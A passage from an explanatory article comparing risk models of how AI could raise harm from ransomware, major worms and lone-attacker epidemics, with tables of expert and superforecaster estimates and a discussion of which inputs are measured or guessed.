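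Respondents expected AI to meet the survey's condition around 2030, the superforecasters about two years earlier than the experts. Those dates now look late, because Halstead and Righetti can't rule out that an open-weight model at Mythos's level, without safeguards, would meet it, and attackers can now download models that perform at about that level on some tests. But nobody has run the experiment with moderately skilled hackers, and none of the exploits Anthropic had published from Mythos had every feature the definition requires. Even if the condition holds, 15% and 41% are probably too high for 2027, because software makers have had months of early access that the survey's main scenario excluded.

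### An epidemic started by one person

Righetti had earlier built a similar model of a lone attacker or a group of up to five making a virus and starting an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* divides potential attackers into biologists with laboratory doctorates, science graduates and everyone else. For each group, the model multiplies the number of people by the share who could make the virus, the share who would overcome the practical obstacles, and the share who would try in a given year. It then multiplies the result by the chance that an epidemic follows and by the number of deaths.

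Righetti compared today's risk with the risk in a future where AI passes two tests. In a trial, it lets an extra 10% of science graduates make a virus of a certain difficulty, and it helps them write attack plans that a panel of experts rates as satisfactory. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's model and gave their own estimates. The table shows medians with 90% ranges.

| | Without the new AI | With it |
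|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, author | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, author | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The medians are close, but the reviewers had seen the estimates in Righetti's draft, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Individual reviewers differed much more, and for several inputs some of their 90% ranges didn't overlap.

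The laboratory trial would directly measure only a small part of the increase. Multiplying the model's central values gives nearly the same results as Righetti's simulation, and it allows the changes to be added one at a time:

| Changes included | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| AI helps science graduates in the laboratory | 0.47% |
| AI also helps the other two groups in the laboratory | 0.69% |
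| More people try, except among biologists with doctorates | 1.14% |

About a third of the increase comes from the effect the trial would measure. The rest comes from Righetti's assumptions that a model good enough to help graduates would help everyone else too, and that more people would try if they were more likely to succeed. Both assumptions are reasonable, but the second accounts for nearly half of the increase. The test of attack plans doesn't change any number in the model, because Righetti assumes that better planning roughly offsets the lower natural ability of the people AI brings in.

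The inputs also amplify each other's effects. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only graduates' laboratory success rate rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only the share of graduates who make an attempt rises to one in a million. If both rise, expected deaths exceed 100,000 a year. A developer who assessed each change separately would greatly underestimate the combined risk.

### Measured inputs and guesses

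Researchers have measured few of the inputs that matter most:

| Input | Basis | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from ransomware against a small firm | Surveys of victims | About fivefold |
| Number of ransomware groups using 2025's AI | Simulated experts | 15-fold |
| Damage from a major worm | Two past attacks and an insurer's scenarios | 150-fold |
| Share of laboratory biologists who would try to start an epidemic in a year | Judgement, from records of other violence | 100-fold |
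| Deaths in such an epidemic | Natural epidemics | 100-fold |

The share of people who would try may be the hardest to measure, because public records miss attempts that police stop or attackers abandon. For one well-known poison, public cases suggest about one attempt every three years in the United States. But some specialists told Righetti that the true number was above ten a year, at least 30 times as many.

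Better tests of AI capability can't do much to narrow the estimate of expected harm while the other inputs stay so uncertain. If a model multiplies three independent inputs that could each be ten times too high or too low, their errors partly cancel, and the product could be off by a factor of about 54 (10^√3). Measuring one input perfectly would reduce that factor only to about 26 (10^√2).

Ratios are more reliable than totals because any input that AI doesn't change cancels out. In Righetti's scenario, AI doesn't change the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic or the number of deaths that follow, so mistakes about either don't affect the estimate that risk rises about sevenfold. The reviewers' medians imply a sixfold rise. A developer can use a ratio to decide which ability to guard against, but a government deciding how much to spend on protection still needs the total.

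Some parts of the models can already be compared with events. The ransomware scenario implies that its 100 criminals together collect about $21 million a year in ransoms. At the same rate per person, the roughly 3,000 ransomware criminals would collect about $600 million, compared with recorded payments of $813 million in 2024. This gives some support to the scenario's starting point, but ransoms are only a fifth of the scenario's damage, and the comparison doesn't test the effect of AI.

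One $10 billion worm attack in 17 years suggests a yearly chance of about 6%, with a 95% range of 0.1% to 29%. The experts' estimate of 12% and the superforecasters' 5% both fall within that range. There is no past epidemic to check the lone-attacker model against, but the Active Site trial provides evidence on one of its conditions, Righetti's laboratory condition. The trial ruled out a gain as large as ten percentage points, so the chatbots of mid-2025 probably didn't meet that condition, although the trial's tasks were different and easier.

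Nobody has checked any risk model's estimate of how much AI adds to harm. Cyberattacks are common enough to make such a check possible, but Murray and colleagues found little public data on attacks that fail. Firms that investigate break-ins could fill this gap by recording the step at which each failed attack stopped. If a new AI model had removed a bottleneck at one step, fewer attacks would stop there after its release and more would reach later steps.
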